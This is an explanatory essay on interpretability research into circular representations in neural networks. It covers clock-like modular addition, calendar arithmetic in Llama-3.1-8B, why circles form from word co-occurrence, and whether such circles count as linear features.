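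But the method needed α = 10, which pushes the point ten times as far from the centre as it normally is. Results also varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the circles in layer 18 may not fully determine what the later layers do. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a footnote for this reason.

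The weekdays are the least convincing case. The results of the swapping experiments made sense only if Monday was 5, instead of the expected 1. The steering experiments were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and say that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. With seven possible starting points, one is likely to fit better than the rest even if the account is incomplete.

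The weekday steering used only periods of 2, 5 and 10, which together determine only the last digit of the sum. That isn't enough to identify the day. If Monday is 1, a sum of 4 means Thursday and a sum of 14 means Sunday. Numbering the days from a different start doesn't help, because two sums that differ by 10 always give different days. The model answers most questions correctly both for sums below 10 and for sums of 10 or more, so it must get the size of the sum from something other than these three circles.

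### Twenty-eight neurons

The model combines the inputs in the layer 18 MLP, so Feucht and colleagues looked there for the neurons responsible. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its output vector, to the residual stream. They measured the share of each output vector's length lying along the directions that carried the answer to ordinary sums, and kept the neurons above a threshold of 0.4, which they chose by eye. This left 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer.

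The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours on the other tasks. All of them were among the 28, except one neuron for hours. To test their importance, the researchers set either these neurons or all the others in the layer 18 MLP to zero.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
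| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition. The drop to 86% came mainly from sums of two large numbers, probably because the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. Without the 28 neurons, the model still does much better than chance on every task, so it must have another way to reach many of the answers.

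The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven hours after 16:00" and "seven months after June". Its output vector also lies close to the plane of the circle with period 10, so it writes to the same circle that its responses follow.

Llama's neurons differ from those in the small networks in one important way. A ReLU neuron works on a single weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron in Llama takes two weighted sums, g·h and u·h, and produces

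SiLU(g·h)·(u·h),

where h is the activation and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It therefore has a multiplication built in, and a product of a term from the month and a term from the offset is exactly what adding angles requires.

At least some of the neurons use it that way. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the offset is 1 more than a multiple of 5. The neuron is therefore strongly active for 15:00 plus six hours. By Feucht and colleagues' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between the two sums like this in the hours task. In the other 11, both sums respond to both inputs. In ordinary addition, this is true of all 28, perhaps because the two numbers are already mixed by the time they reach the neurons.

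The position on a circle comes from the sum of the neurons' output vectors, and no single neuron gives it. In the plane of the circle, each neuron's output vector is an arrow along a fixed line, and the neuron's activation sets the arrow's length and which way it points. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, and the arrows for period 5 add up to one that points to about 144°, the position of 2 on a circle of five. The sum points to about 72° for period 10 and about 36° for period 20. Feucht and colleagues show this with recorded activations and do not derive it from the weights, so it's not yet clear how closely the neurons follow the clock formula.

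### August plus six, one circle at a time

In the example, the model converts August to 8, and its neurons compute 8 + 6 for each period in parallel. The angles below are ideal values.

| Period | Angle of 8 | Angle of 6 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14 |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14 |

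For period 10, the angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°. The first three rows narrow the sum to 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on. Period 20 rules out 4 and 24, and period 50 rules out 34. Of the sums that can occur in these month questions, only 14 is left. Later layers convert 14 to February.

In principle, the circles of period 2 and 5 are unnecessary, because the last digit already determines both remainders. The circle of period 50 alone could identify every sum up to 50. But neighbouring numbers are only 7.2° apart on that circle, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle of period 2, 13 and 15 are both 180° from 14.

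Feucht and colleagues tested this by removing the two neurons with period 2, and probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side. Having several circles helps small networks in much the same way, by separating the correct answer from close alternatives.

### How Llama's method compares with the small networks

| | Small transformer, addition modulo 113 | GPT-J, ordinary addition | Llama-3.1-8B, calendar questions |
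|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for the inputs | Five for each number | Number circles and a straight line | A circle of days or months at the word itself, then number circles |
| Periods | About 2.2, 2.7, 2.8, 3.2 and 8.1 | 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
| Where the inputs combine | The only MLP layer, perhaps with help from attention | MLPs in layers 14 to 18 | Neurons with built-in multiplication in the layer 18 MLP |
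| How the model reads out the answer | Output weights compare the sum with every candidate on each circle | MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few heads, turn the sum into logits | Later layers convert the sum to a day or month in an unknown way |
| What happens past the end of the cycle | The circles wrap at 113 | Ordinary sums do not wrap | A separate step after the addition |

On each circle, Llama combines two angles to get the angle of their sum, modulo that circle's period, much as the small network does. In the small network, each period fits into 113 a whole number of times, so a sum of 120 falls on the same points as 7 and wraps automatically. But only one of Llama's six periods, the period of 2, fits evenly into 12, and none fits evenly into 7. The sums 2 and 14 therefore fall on different points of most of its circles, and the model has to subtract 12 in some other way.

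The results also leave open how the circle of months contributes to the answer. In their interventions, Engels and colleagues supplied the new month only as a position on that circle, and the answer still shifted. But any linear function of that position is a wave of period 12 plus a constant. It cannot produce a wave of period 5 or 10, so no linear step can turn the circle of months into the number circles.

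If Llama 3 8B adds the same way as its successor, some nonlinear step must convert the month to a number before layer 18. The MLP layers at the month's position are the obvious candidates, because patching showed that they matter for the answer, but nobody seems to have traced the conversion. Such a conversion would make the circle of months part of how the model gets the answer, even though the model doesn't add by moving round it.

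The evidence for base-10 addition also comes from only one model. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models work the same way, and no replication in a second model seems to have appeared. In the earlier experiments, most of Mistral 7B's wrong months were exactly one month too early. A working circle of period 2 should make off-by-one errors in the sum rare. The mistakes could have come from the later conversion of the sum to a month, or Mistral may add in a different way.

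Every question in the study also asked the model to count forwards. Nobody has tested whether the model uses the same neurons for "four months before July", or for the number of months between July and September. Subtraction could use the same circles with the offset's angle reversed, but the result could be below 1, and the model would then need another way to convert it to a valid month.

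## Why do circles form in each kind of network?

In both kinds of network, circles are the natural mathematical result of fitting a pattern that stays the same when every item moves one place along its cycle. This pattern is the addition table for small arithmetic networks and how often words occur near each other for language models. Small networks also use their circles to add, so the sums they train on are an obvious reason for the circles to form. Arithmetic explains the circles in language models poorly, because GPT-2 has clear circles of days and months but can't do calendar sums, and Llama-3.1-8B does these sums by adding ordinary numbers.

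### What a shift does to a wave

If a + b = c modulo p, then (a + 1) + b = c + 1 modulo p, so adding 1 to both a and c leaves the set of true sums unchanged. The months have a similar symmetry in text if January and February appear together about as often as February and March, and so on round the year.

Shifting a cosine by one place gives a mixture of only the cosine and sine at the same frequency, by the identity for cos(w(a + b)), with w = 2πk/p as before. A problem with this shift symmetry therefore splits into separate problems, one for each frequency. The symmetry alone does not determine which frequencies a network will use, or how many.

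### The widest margin

Many different sets of weights let a network add correctly modulo p. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training produces waves. Their answer uses the margin, which is the smallest amount, over all pairs (a, b), by which the logit of the right answer exceeds the highest logit of any wrong answer. Any network that adds correctly can widen its margin by scaling up its weights, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

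Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's construction. Each neuron has three lists of weights, u, v and w, and adds (uₐ + v_b)²·w_c to the logit of answer c. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113.
- The training data are the complete addition table.
- The total size of the weights is (Σ‖ωᵢ‖³)^(1/3), where ‖ωᵢ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights of neuron i.

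In every network that reaches the largest possible margin under these conditions, each neuron uses a single frequency for both its input and output weights, and every possible frequency occurs in at least one neuron.

A neuron of a given size helps the right answer more when it uses one frequency than when it mixes several. Averaged over the whole table, the terms uₐ² and v_b² help the right answer no more than the wrong ones, so only the cross term 2·uₐ·v_b·w_c matters. Its benefit is a sum over frequencies, and each frequency contributes the product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and w. If a neuron divides its squared length equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 0.71 of its former value and each product of three falls to 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, so the mixed neuron contributes 29% less than a single-frequency neuron of the same size.

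The network as a whole needs every frequency because its margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. When all the frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −1/2. With only five frequencies, some wrong answers score closer to the right answer than others do.

This theorem describes the best possible network, not the training process. To connect the two, Morwani and colleagues use an earlier result showing that, as a penalty on the size of the weights shrinks to zero, the networks that minimise the loss plus the penalty approach the maximum margin. The argument assumes that training finds a global minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In their experiments, though, the margin of a trained network did approach the predicted maximum. The theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared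 weights, but one that they trained on addition modulo 71 also learned single waves.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. The neurons now raise their input to a power equal to the number of inputs, and the measure of size changes to match. Each neuron still uses one frequency, and the phases of its input weights add up to the phase of its output weights. The required width grows quickly, from 184 neurons for two inputs to 2,944 for four when p = 47, although Li and colleagues say that fewer may be enough.

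Neither theorem exactly fits the transformer with p = 113, because that network has attention and a learned embedding and keeps only five of its 56 frequencies. The margin argument explains why its neurons specialise, but not why the other 51 frequencies disappear.

### Rotations as a special case

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, showed that the clock algorithm belongs to a larger family. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of reversible operations that can be carried out in succession. Addition modulo 113 is the group of rotations of a regular polygon with 113 corners. The 120 ways to reorder five objects form another group.

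A representation of a group, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a followed by b. It is irreducible if no smaller subspace stays in place under all the matrices. (This is a different property from the irreducibility of a feature in Engels and colleagues' definition.) For addition modulo p, the irreducible representation at frequency k assigns to n the rotation by the angle wn:

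ρ(n) = [cos(wn), −sin(wn); sin(wn), cos(wn)],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The general algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c. The score for c is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. For rotations the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score apart from the factor of 2.

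Chughtai and colleagues proved that this algorithm gives the right answer the highest score for any finite group, though other answers can tie with it if two elements share a matrix. The theorem doesn't show that networks will learn the algorithm during training. Their evidence for that comes from trained networks. In a network that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%.

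Networks that started from different random weights learned different representations, and the number of representations and the order in which they were learned also varied. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the family of solutions is predictable but that which members a given network learns is arbitrary. For modular addition, the members are the frequencies.

### A race inside each neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how random weights settle on a frequency during training. Their network has one hidden layer and adds its two inputs before passing them to the neurons. Before training, each neuron's weights are random, so they contain a little of every frequency. At frequency k, the input weights include a wave α·cos(wn + φ) and the output weights a wave β·cos(wn + ψ).

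While the weights are still small, the help that frequency k gives to the right answer is proportional to

α²·β·cos(2φ − ψ).

Gradient descent therefore increases α at a rate proportional to αβ, and β at a rate proportional to α². A frequency that starts out larger also grows faster, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. The cosine slows down any frequency whose phases do not match. Training also turns the phases towards ψ = 2φ, where the cosine equals 1. (This is the phase condition in Gromov's formula when both inputs have the same phase.)

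He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest phase mismatch outgrows the others in the same neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. The main proof assumes squaring neurons, small starting weights and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. In their experiments, they trained networks with ReLU neurons on the complete table for p = 23. Each of the 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

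This single-neuron account fills a gap in the margin argument, which relies on an unusual measure of weight size and doesn't follow the path of training. It also gives a specific reason for the arbitrariness that Chughtai and colleagues saw. But in a transformer with a learned embedding, all the neurons read from the same table of vectors, so the races among frequencies in different neurons are probably not independent. The account may therefore only partly explain why such a network keeps just a few frequencies.

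### From word counts to a circle of months

Language models learn about days and months from text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circle of months to how often pairs of months appear near each other. They prove their results for word embeddings, which are much simpler than today's language models and came before them. An algorithm such as word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, learned only from which words appear together.

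Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear within the same short stretch of text. The relevant quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)],

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. For a pair that occurs together twice as often as chance, M is 0.67. The argument then has four steps.

1. *Only the interval matters.* Assume that M for two months depends only on the number of months between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), counting modulo 12. Each row of the 12 × 12 table for the months is then the row above it moved one place along. A matrix like this is called circulant.

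2. *Its eigenvectors are waves.* An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Multiply the table by the wave cos(2πkj/12). Entry i of the result is the sum of C(d)·cos(2πk(i − d)/12) over all intervals d. Since C(d) = C(−d), the sine parts cancel, and what remains is λₖ·cos(2πki/12), with

 λₖ = Σ C(d)·cos(2πkd/12).

 The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue.

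3. *Word vectors reproduce the table.* If the vectors have enough dimensions, the inner product of the vectors for two words equals their entry in M. (This also requires that M have no negative eigenvalues.) The inner products fix the arrangement of the points, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole.

4. *Each frequency gives a circle.* The vector for month i therefore has the coordinates √(λₖ/6)·cos(2πki/12) and √(λₖ/6)·sin(2πki/12) for each k from 1 to 5. The two have the same scale because their eigenvalues are equal, so the points lie on a circle and not on a stretched ellipse. (At k = 6 there is no sine wave, and the months just alternate between two values.)

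The months thus lie on several circles at once, like the numbers in a small network. The formula for λₖ implies that the k = 1 circle is largest when C falls steadily with distance. The k = 1 wave gives neighbouring months a positive weight and distant months a negative one, so the large values of C add to the sum and only the small ones subtract. At k = 6, the large values for neighbouring months subtract instead.

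In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues measure distance so that the whole year has length 2, and they write

C(x) = Σ exp(−|x + 2m|/σ), summed over all whole numbers m.

The sum is there because "January" near "April" may refer to the January before or after it, or to one in another year. The radius of the circle with frequency n is then proportional to

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)].

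This formula is exact in the limit of very many evenly spaced items. With σ = 1, each term in C shrinks by a factor of e over half a year. The first three amplitudes are

a₁ = √(2/10.87) = 0.43, a₂ = √(2/40.48) = 0.22 and a₃ = √(2/89.83) = 0.15,

so the first circle is about 1.9 times as large as the second. The exact formula for twelve months gives nearly the same ratio, 1.86, and puts about 61% of the variance in the plane of the first circle. PCA would therefore find the ring in calendar order first. The next component bends the ring up and down twice a year, which gives it the shape of a saddle.

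### Do real texts and models behave this way?

Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words from a 25,000-word vocabulary in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The table for the months was close to circulant, and the exponential curve fitted well except for the entries that pair a month with itself. Word embeddings from these counts put the months on a circle in calendar order. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so the researchers excluded it when computing the principal components.

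One assumption clearly fails, since the full matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still arise if the positive and negative parts of the matrix each depend only on the interval. However, the theory then no longer predicts the overall size of the circles accurately, though their relative sizes still appear to match.

The same arrangement appears in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month. When the prompt was just the name of the month, "May" stayed off the circle through all the layers. With the full prompt, it moved into place as the activations passed through the model. Word embeddings don't change with context, so the theory explains the starting arrangement but not how context corrects it. The evidence from Gemma also shows only that the shape matches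 the theory's prediction, since nobody has proved the theorem for a transformer.

The theory also explains why Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a ring in GPT-2, even though years don't repeat. If two years co-occur less often the further apart they are, the first component runs from the earliest years to the latest, while the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so together they form a horseshoe. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars that the years around them break the symmetry. A rounded shape is therefore weak evidence that a concept is cyclic unless the two ends meet.

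### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle came only from counts of how often months appear near each other, removing those counts should make it disappear. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the counts, not the text. They set Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months, which makes the entries of M for those pairs zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months (again without "May") on a circle in the right order, and the inner products between months were close to the original values that had been deleted.

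Their explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". Two winter months therefore keep similar company even if they never meet. To make this precise, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences which words appear. Word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

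P(i | t) = P(i)·[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a seasonal curve with its peak at zero. If words occur independently of each other once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u)·g(u + Δ). The dependence on the interval is now a result and not an assumption. But the model needs every seasonal word to have the same curve g, and it needs their favourite times to be spread evenly over the year, which is only roughly plausible.

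The model also explains why the circle is so robust. The seasonal waves in M get stronger with the number of seasonal words, while pairs of months account for only 144 of its 625 million entries. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words keeps only the strongest patterns, so it fills in any of those entries that are missing from the seasonal pattern.

In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still with the counts between months removed, and the months again formed a circle. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The team chose the seasonal words by how closely their vectors matched the months, so the test shows that a few such words are enough, but it is not independent evidence that season is the hidden variable. All these removal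 tests used word embeddings. A stronger test would remove the sentences that produce these counts from the text and train a language model on the rest.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* offers another account, starting from the distances between a concept's values. The two accounts are compatible, because if the similarity between two activations depends only on the number of days between them, the table of similarities is circulant and the same waves follow. Karkada and colleagues add a reason why similarity should depend on the interval, found in the text itself.

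### Which frequency comes out on top

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the order of the points. This comparison is an inference from the results above, not a finding of any one paper.

In addition modulo a prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so a network is equally likely to learn each one if its starting weights are random and the tokens have no built-in order. Which frequency it learns in a particular run depends on those starting weights and on which sums are in the training set. A small network trained only on weekday sums would be as likely to arrange the days in the order Monday, Saturday, Thursday as in the order Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday.

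The same relabelling would change the statistics of text. If we multiply the numbers of the months by 5, neighbouring months end up five places apart, and months that often occur together are no longer close. Co-occurrence falls steadily with distance only in the original order, so the lowest frequency gets the largest circle, whatever the random initialization. This fits the observation that the rings of days and months in language models are in calendar order, while the lowest frequency that the transformer with p = 113 kept was 14.

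Multiplying by 5 preserves addition modulo 12, even though 12 is not prime. A small network trained only on month sums should therefore be as likely to learn a circle that places January between June and August as one that places it between December and February, which would be easy to test.

### Chords, stars and output weights

A study of musical chords shows that text does not always favour the lowest frequency. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theorem from cycles to other symmetry groups. If a group of operations rearranges a set of words without changing their co-occurrence table, the word vectors consist of entries from that group's irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found the same objects in networks trained on group operations. Storan and colleagues note that the group operation was the task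 in that earlier work, whereas in theirs the group acts on the concepts in the data.

They first repeated the analysis of months on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average for each interval explained 87% of the variation among pairs of months, so the symmetry is good but not exact.

They then took the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving all the chords up by the same amount, or exchanging major and minor by a mirror operation, leaves the co-occurrence table nearly unchanged, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of its variation. The largest circle arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, where each is seven semitones above the last. If we number the chords by semitone, this circle has frequency 5, because each semitone is then five twelfths of a turn, and seven of them come to one twelfth less than three full turns. The data still determine the frequency, because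 chords a fifth apart are often neighbours in this music and frequency 5 places them side by side on the circle.

Their third case is a sphere of stars and constellations in the activations of language models. The theory predicts both the sphere and finer patterns on it, and the patterns appeared in the expected order in five of seven models. Word counts from four stargazing guides gave a weaker version of the same sphere. However, Storan and colleagues chose those guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts tracked positions in the sky, so the agreement is partly due to selection.

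*Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) starts from next-token prediction, the objective language models are trained on, rather than from co-occurrence counts. It models only the last step, where output weights turn a final activation into logits, and assumes that the rest of the network can produce any activations within a limit on their total size. Its example is a set of seven prompts such as "Starting on Monday, when will you finish the project?", one for each day. The theorem assumes that moving the starting day forward by one moves the whole distribution of correct answers forward by one. At the global optimum, the table of logits is then exactly circulant, as are the inner products among the output weights and among the activations. The output weights for the days in Mistral-7B-Instruct showed approximately this pattern.

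However, a circulant table does not guarantee a visible ring, because seven vectors that are all equally far apart also have a circulant table, with circles of the same size at all three frequencies. Du and colleagues prove that the output weights take this equidistant form when the possible answers are fully interchangeable, as they assume favourite colours are. A ring also requires some days to be more closely associated than others.

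### What the origin leaves open

A statistical origin explains the shape of a representation but not its use. The Wikipedia embeddings have a circle of months even though they do no computation, so a language model could inherit the circle from its training text without using it. The interventions of Engels and colleagues indicate that later layers can read the starting day from the circle. We could not have learned this from word counts, nor can we learn from them how Llama-3.1-8B turns a month into a number before it adds.

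They also don't rule out that the need to predict dates strengthens the circle during training. Karkada and colleagues' theorem concerns models that learn only from pairs of words, while a transformer also trains on sentences such as "The lease ends three months after June". Separating the two influences would require training models on texts that differ only in whether they contain such sentences.

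The number circles in Llama-3.1-8B, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, need further explanation. If numbers simply occurred more often near numbers of similar size, slow waves would dominate, as they do for years. For a circle of period 10 to form, 14 must resemble 24 more than it resembles 19. That resemblance could come from the way we write numbers. Gemma 2 2B processes each digit as a separate token, and Karkada and colleagues found that its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar.

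## Do circular representations count as nonlinear?

Whether circular representations are exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means, and researchers have used the word for at least four different claims. Circles clearly violate two of these claims and mostly satisfy a third. Whether they satisfy the fourth depends on which property one wants to read from them.

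### Four claims under one name

Let x be the activation vector at some place in a network.

- *One direction per feature.* Each feature has a single fixed vector W, and one number z gives its strength. The activation is x = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + …
- *Adding and scaling.* The contributions of different features add up, and multiplying a contribution by a positive number changes how strongly the feature is present but not its value. A contribution may have several dimensions, so x = c + r₁f₁(v₁) + r₂f₂(v₂) + …, where v is a feature's value (such as Tuesday), f(v) is the vector for that value and r is the intensity.
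- *Linear readability.* A linear probe can recover the property. For a yes-or-no property, w·x + b is positive for exactly those inputs that have it. For a number q, w·x + b equals q, apart from noise.
- *Linear in the quantity.* The activation for a quantity q is x = q·u + c, with fixed vectors u and c. Equal steps in q then give equal steps in x, and the points lie on a straight line.

| Claim | Circles in the network that adds modulo 113 | Circle of weekdays in language models |
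|---|---|---|
| One direction per feature | No. Each circle needs two directions. | No, if the day of the week is one feature. |
| Adding and scaling | Yes, in the clock formula. The circles add up to one embedding, and a longer vector gives larger scores for the same answer. | Mostly. Stronger activations lie further out along the same ray. |
| Linear readability | Yes for any single number, no for odd against even. | Yes for any single day or the weekend, no for alternate days on the k = 1 circle. |
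| Linear in the quantity | No. The steps between numbers change direction. | No, for the same reason. |

Whether a circle breaks the rule of one direction per feature depends on what counts as a feature. We could count each day as a feature with its own direction in the plane. These seven features would fit the formula, but their vectors overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. We could also count the cosine and the sine as two features. But any rotation of the axes gives an equally good pair, and Engels and colleagues designed their measures of irreducibility to rule out such splits.

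A model can add vectors for different features and still tell the features apart, but this fails for two values of the same circular feature. On the k = 1 circle, the points for Monday and Wednesday add up to 1.25 times the point for Tuesday, so a model that added both days' vectors at one token position would represent a strong Tuesday. If the seven days had perpendicular directions, the sum would still identify Monday and Wednesday.

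The evidence for scaling in language models is indirect. Engels and colleagues' weekday points form a cone in which distance from the origin mostly reflects intensity. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B's number circles by moving points to ten times their normal radius, which makes sense if the radius controls intensity.

A circular code for the days of the week is not linear in the day number n, because equal steps in n move the point by different vectors. From Monday to Tuesday it moves by (−0.38, 0.78), and from Tuesday to Wednesday by (−0.85, 0.19). The same code is, however, linear in the pair (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). It is also linear in a one-hot vector for the day, but so is every lookup table, including a random one. Calling a code linear or nonlinear is therefore informative only if we fix the quantity in advance.

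### The dispute over a title

Engels and colleagues first titled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That title is true if "linear" means one direction per feature. If "linear" means that features add and scale, the title claims much more than the experiments show, because a circle in its own plane can still add to other features.

Chris Olah responded in July 2024 with a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. He traced part of the confusion to his own team's earlier work, which defined a representation as linear if features correspond to directions and then described several active features as a sum of those directions. This definition did not separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense.

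Olah thinks it matters much more whether features add and scale than how many dimensions they have. Most interpretability research can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if features do not add and scale, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights. He therefore proposed reserving the term "linear representation" for features that add and scale, regardless of dimension.

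This definition still restricts the shape of a multidimensional feature. Each value must have a ray along which the feature goes from absent to strong, and all the rays must start at a common zero point, so a change in value must be a change in angle. A circle around the zero point meets these requirements, as does the cone of weekdays.

Olah also used the rays to defend older evidence for linearity, such as the linear probes for Othello boards. A probe tests for one property chosen beforehand, and that property has its own ray even in a multidimensional feature. But a continuous feature has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special.

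Olah was unsure whether to add a third requirement, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. For well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from the other two requirements. On a circle, though, neighbouring rays are nearly parallel, so a probe for one value also responds to the values beside it. A network may therefore need to use more dimensions to separate neighbouring values. Olah warned that if a shape looks clean in the first few principal components, researchers may dismiss the remaining dimensions as noise when they are part of the geometry.

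Olah suggested continuity as a test of whether a shape is one multidimensional feature or a group of one-dimensional features that occur together. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a single multidimensional feature. Gupta and colleagues found no such meaning in the arcs between days, and the model's low sensitivity at the seven days distinguishes their rays from others in the plane. By Olah's test, then, the weekday circle is closer to seven directions that share a plane than to a continuous feature. This is compatible with a version of the claim that features are directions, but it doesn't explain the order of those directions.

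Jake Mendel had written about this order a month before Olah's note, in a post for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research titled *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). Mendel asked what it would take to explain an activation space to someone else. Suppose a sparse autoencoder worked perfectly, and we could describe every feature in words and say when it is active. According to the superposition hypothesis, the other person could then choose nearly perpendicular vectors at random, perhaps accounting for which features tend to occur together, and get an equally good space.

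Mendel argued that they could not. The copy might have a vector for each day but place them in the wrong order, and later layers could then do less with it. Sending the exact vectors would fix the copy but explain nothing, because it would only provide a large table of numbers. For Mendel, the interesting part of the weekday result was therefore the order of the days, not the similarity of their vectors or the subspace they share.

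This objection is compatible with linearity in Olah's sense. The activation can still be a sum of feature vectors and can still be read with linear probes. Mendel argues that this description is incomplete.

He also suspected that such structure is common, and that researchers found circles first because they fit in a two-dimensional plot and were already familiar from modular addition. One of Engels's co-authors replied in the comments that the team's search had found few such shapes, though it might have missed others. The team had also tried grouping dictionary vectors by how often they were active together, but this produced no interesting clusters.

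Another commenter argued, more technically, that superposition can't be defended by calling the circle "just" a pattern of overlaps between feature vectors. The overlaps between all pairs do determine how the vectors are arranged, apart from a rotation of the whole space. But in the superposition hypothesis, only the total interference a feature receives from the others matters, not which features cause it. On a circle, it clearly matters which days overlap. In a later review, Adam Scherlis agreed that the overlaps have meaning and that the hypothesis, which treats them as a side effect of limited space, does not account for this.

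Engels and colleagues first revised their paper under the old title, splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two parts: that all representations lie along lines, and that a model's state is a sparse sum of them. They disputed only the first. In a footnote, they credited the discussion with producing a consensus around this split and agreed that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles are nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension, which is the sense they intended in the title. For the final version, they changed "Linear" in the title to "One-Dimensionally Linear".

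The new title fits the evidence better. But lying in a linear subspace is a weak condition, because any seven points lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions. The condition is informative only when the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of points.

### What a straight line can separate

We have to test linear readability one property at a time. In a plane, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property is a straight line with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the probe can only separate a group of points from the rest if they are consecutive around the circle.

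With Monday as 0 and k = 1, the days are in calendar order. A line can separate any single day from the rest, or Saturday and Sunday together. But it cannot separate the odd-numbered days, Tuesday (1), Thursday (3) and Saturday (5), from the even-numbered ones, because every odd-numbered day has an even-numbered day on either side. The best line classifies five of the seven days correctly, while answering "even" every time gets four.

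At k = 3, the order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. The odd numbers 5, 3 and 1 are neighbours, so a line can separate them from the even numbers. For example, a probe can project each point onto the direction of Thursday's point. This gives 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Saturday, −0.22 for Monday and Sunday, and −0.90 for Wednesday and Friday. Any threshold between −0.22 and 0.62 separates odd from even. But Saturday and Sunday are now three places apart, so no line can separate the weekend from the other days.

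| Question | k = 1 only | k = 3 only | Both circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it Tuesday? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the weekend? | Yes | No | Yes |
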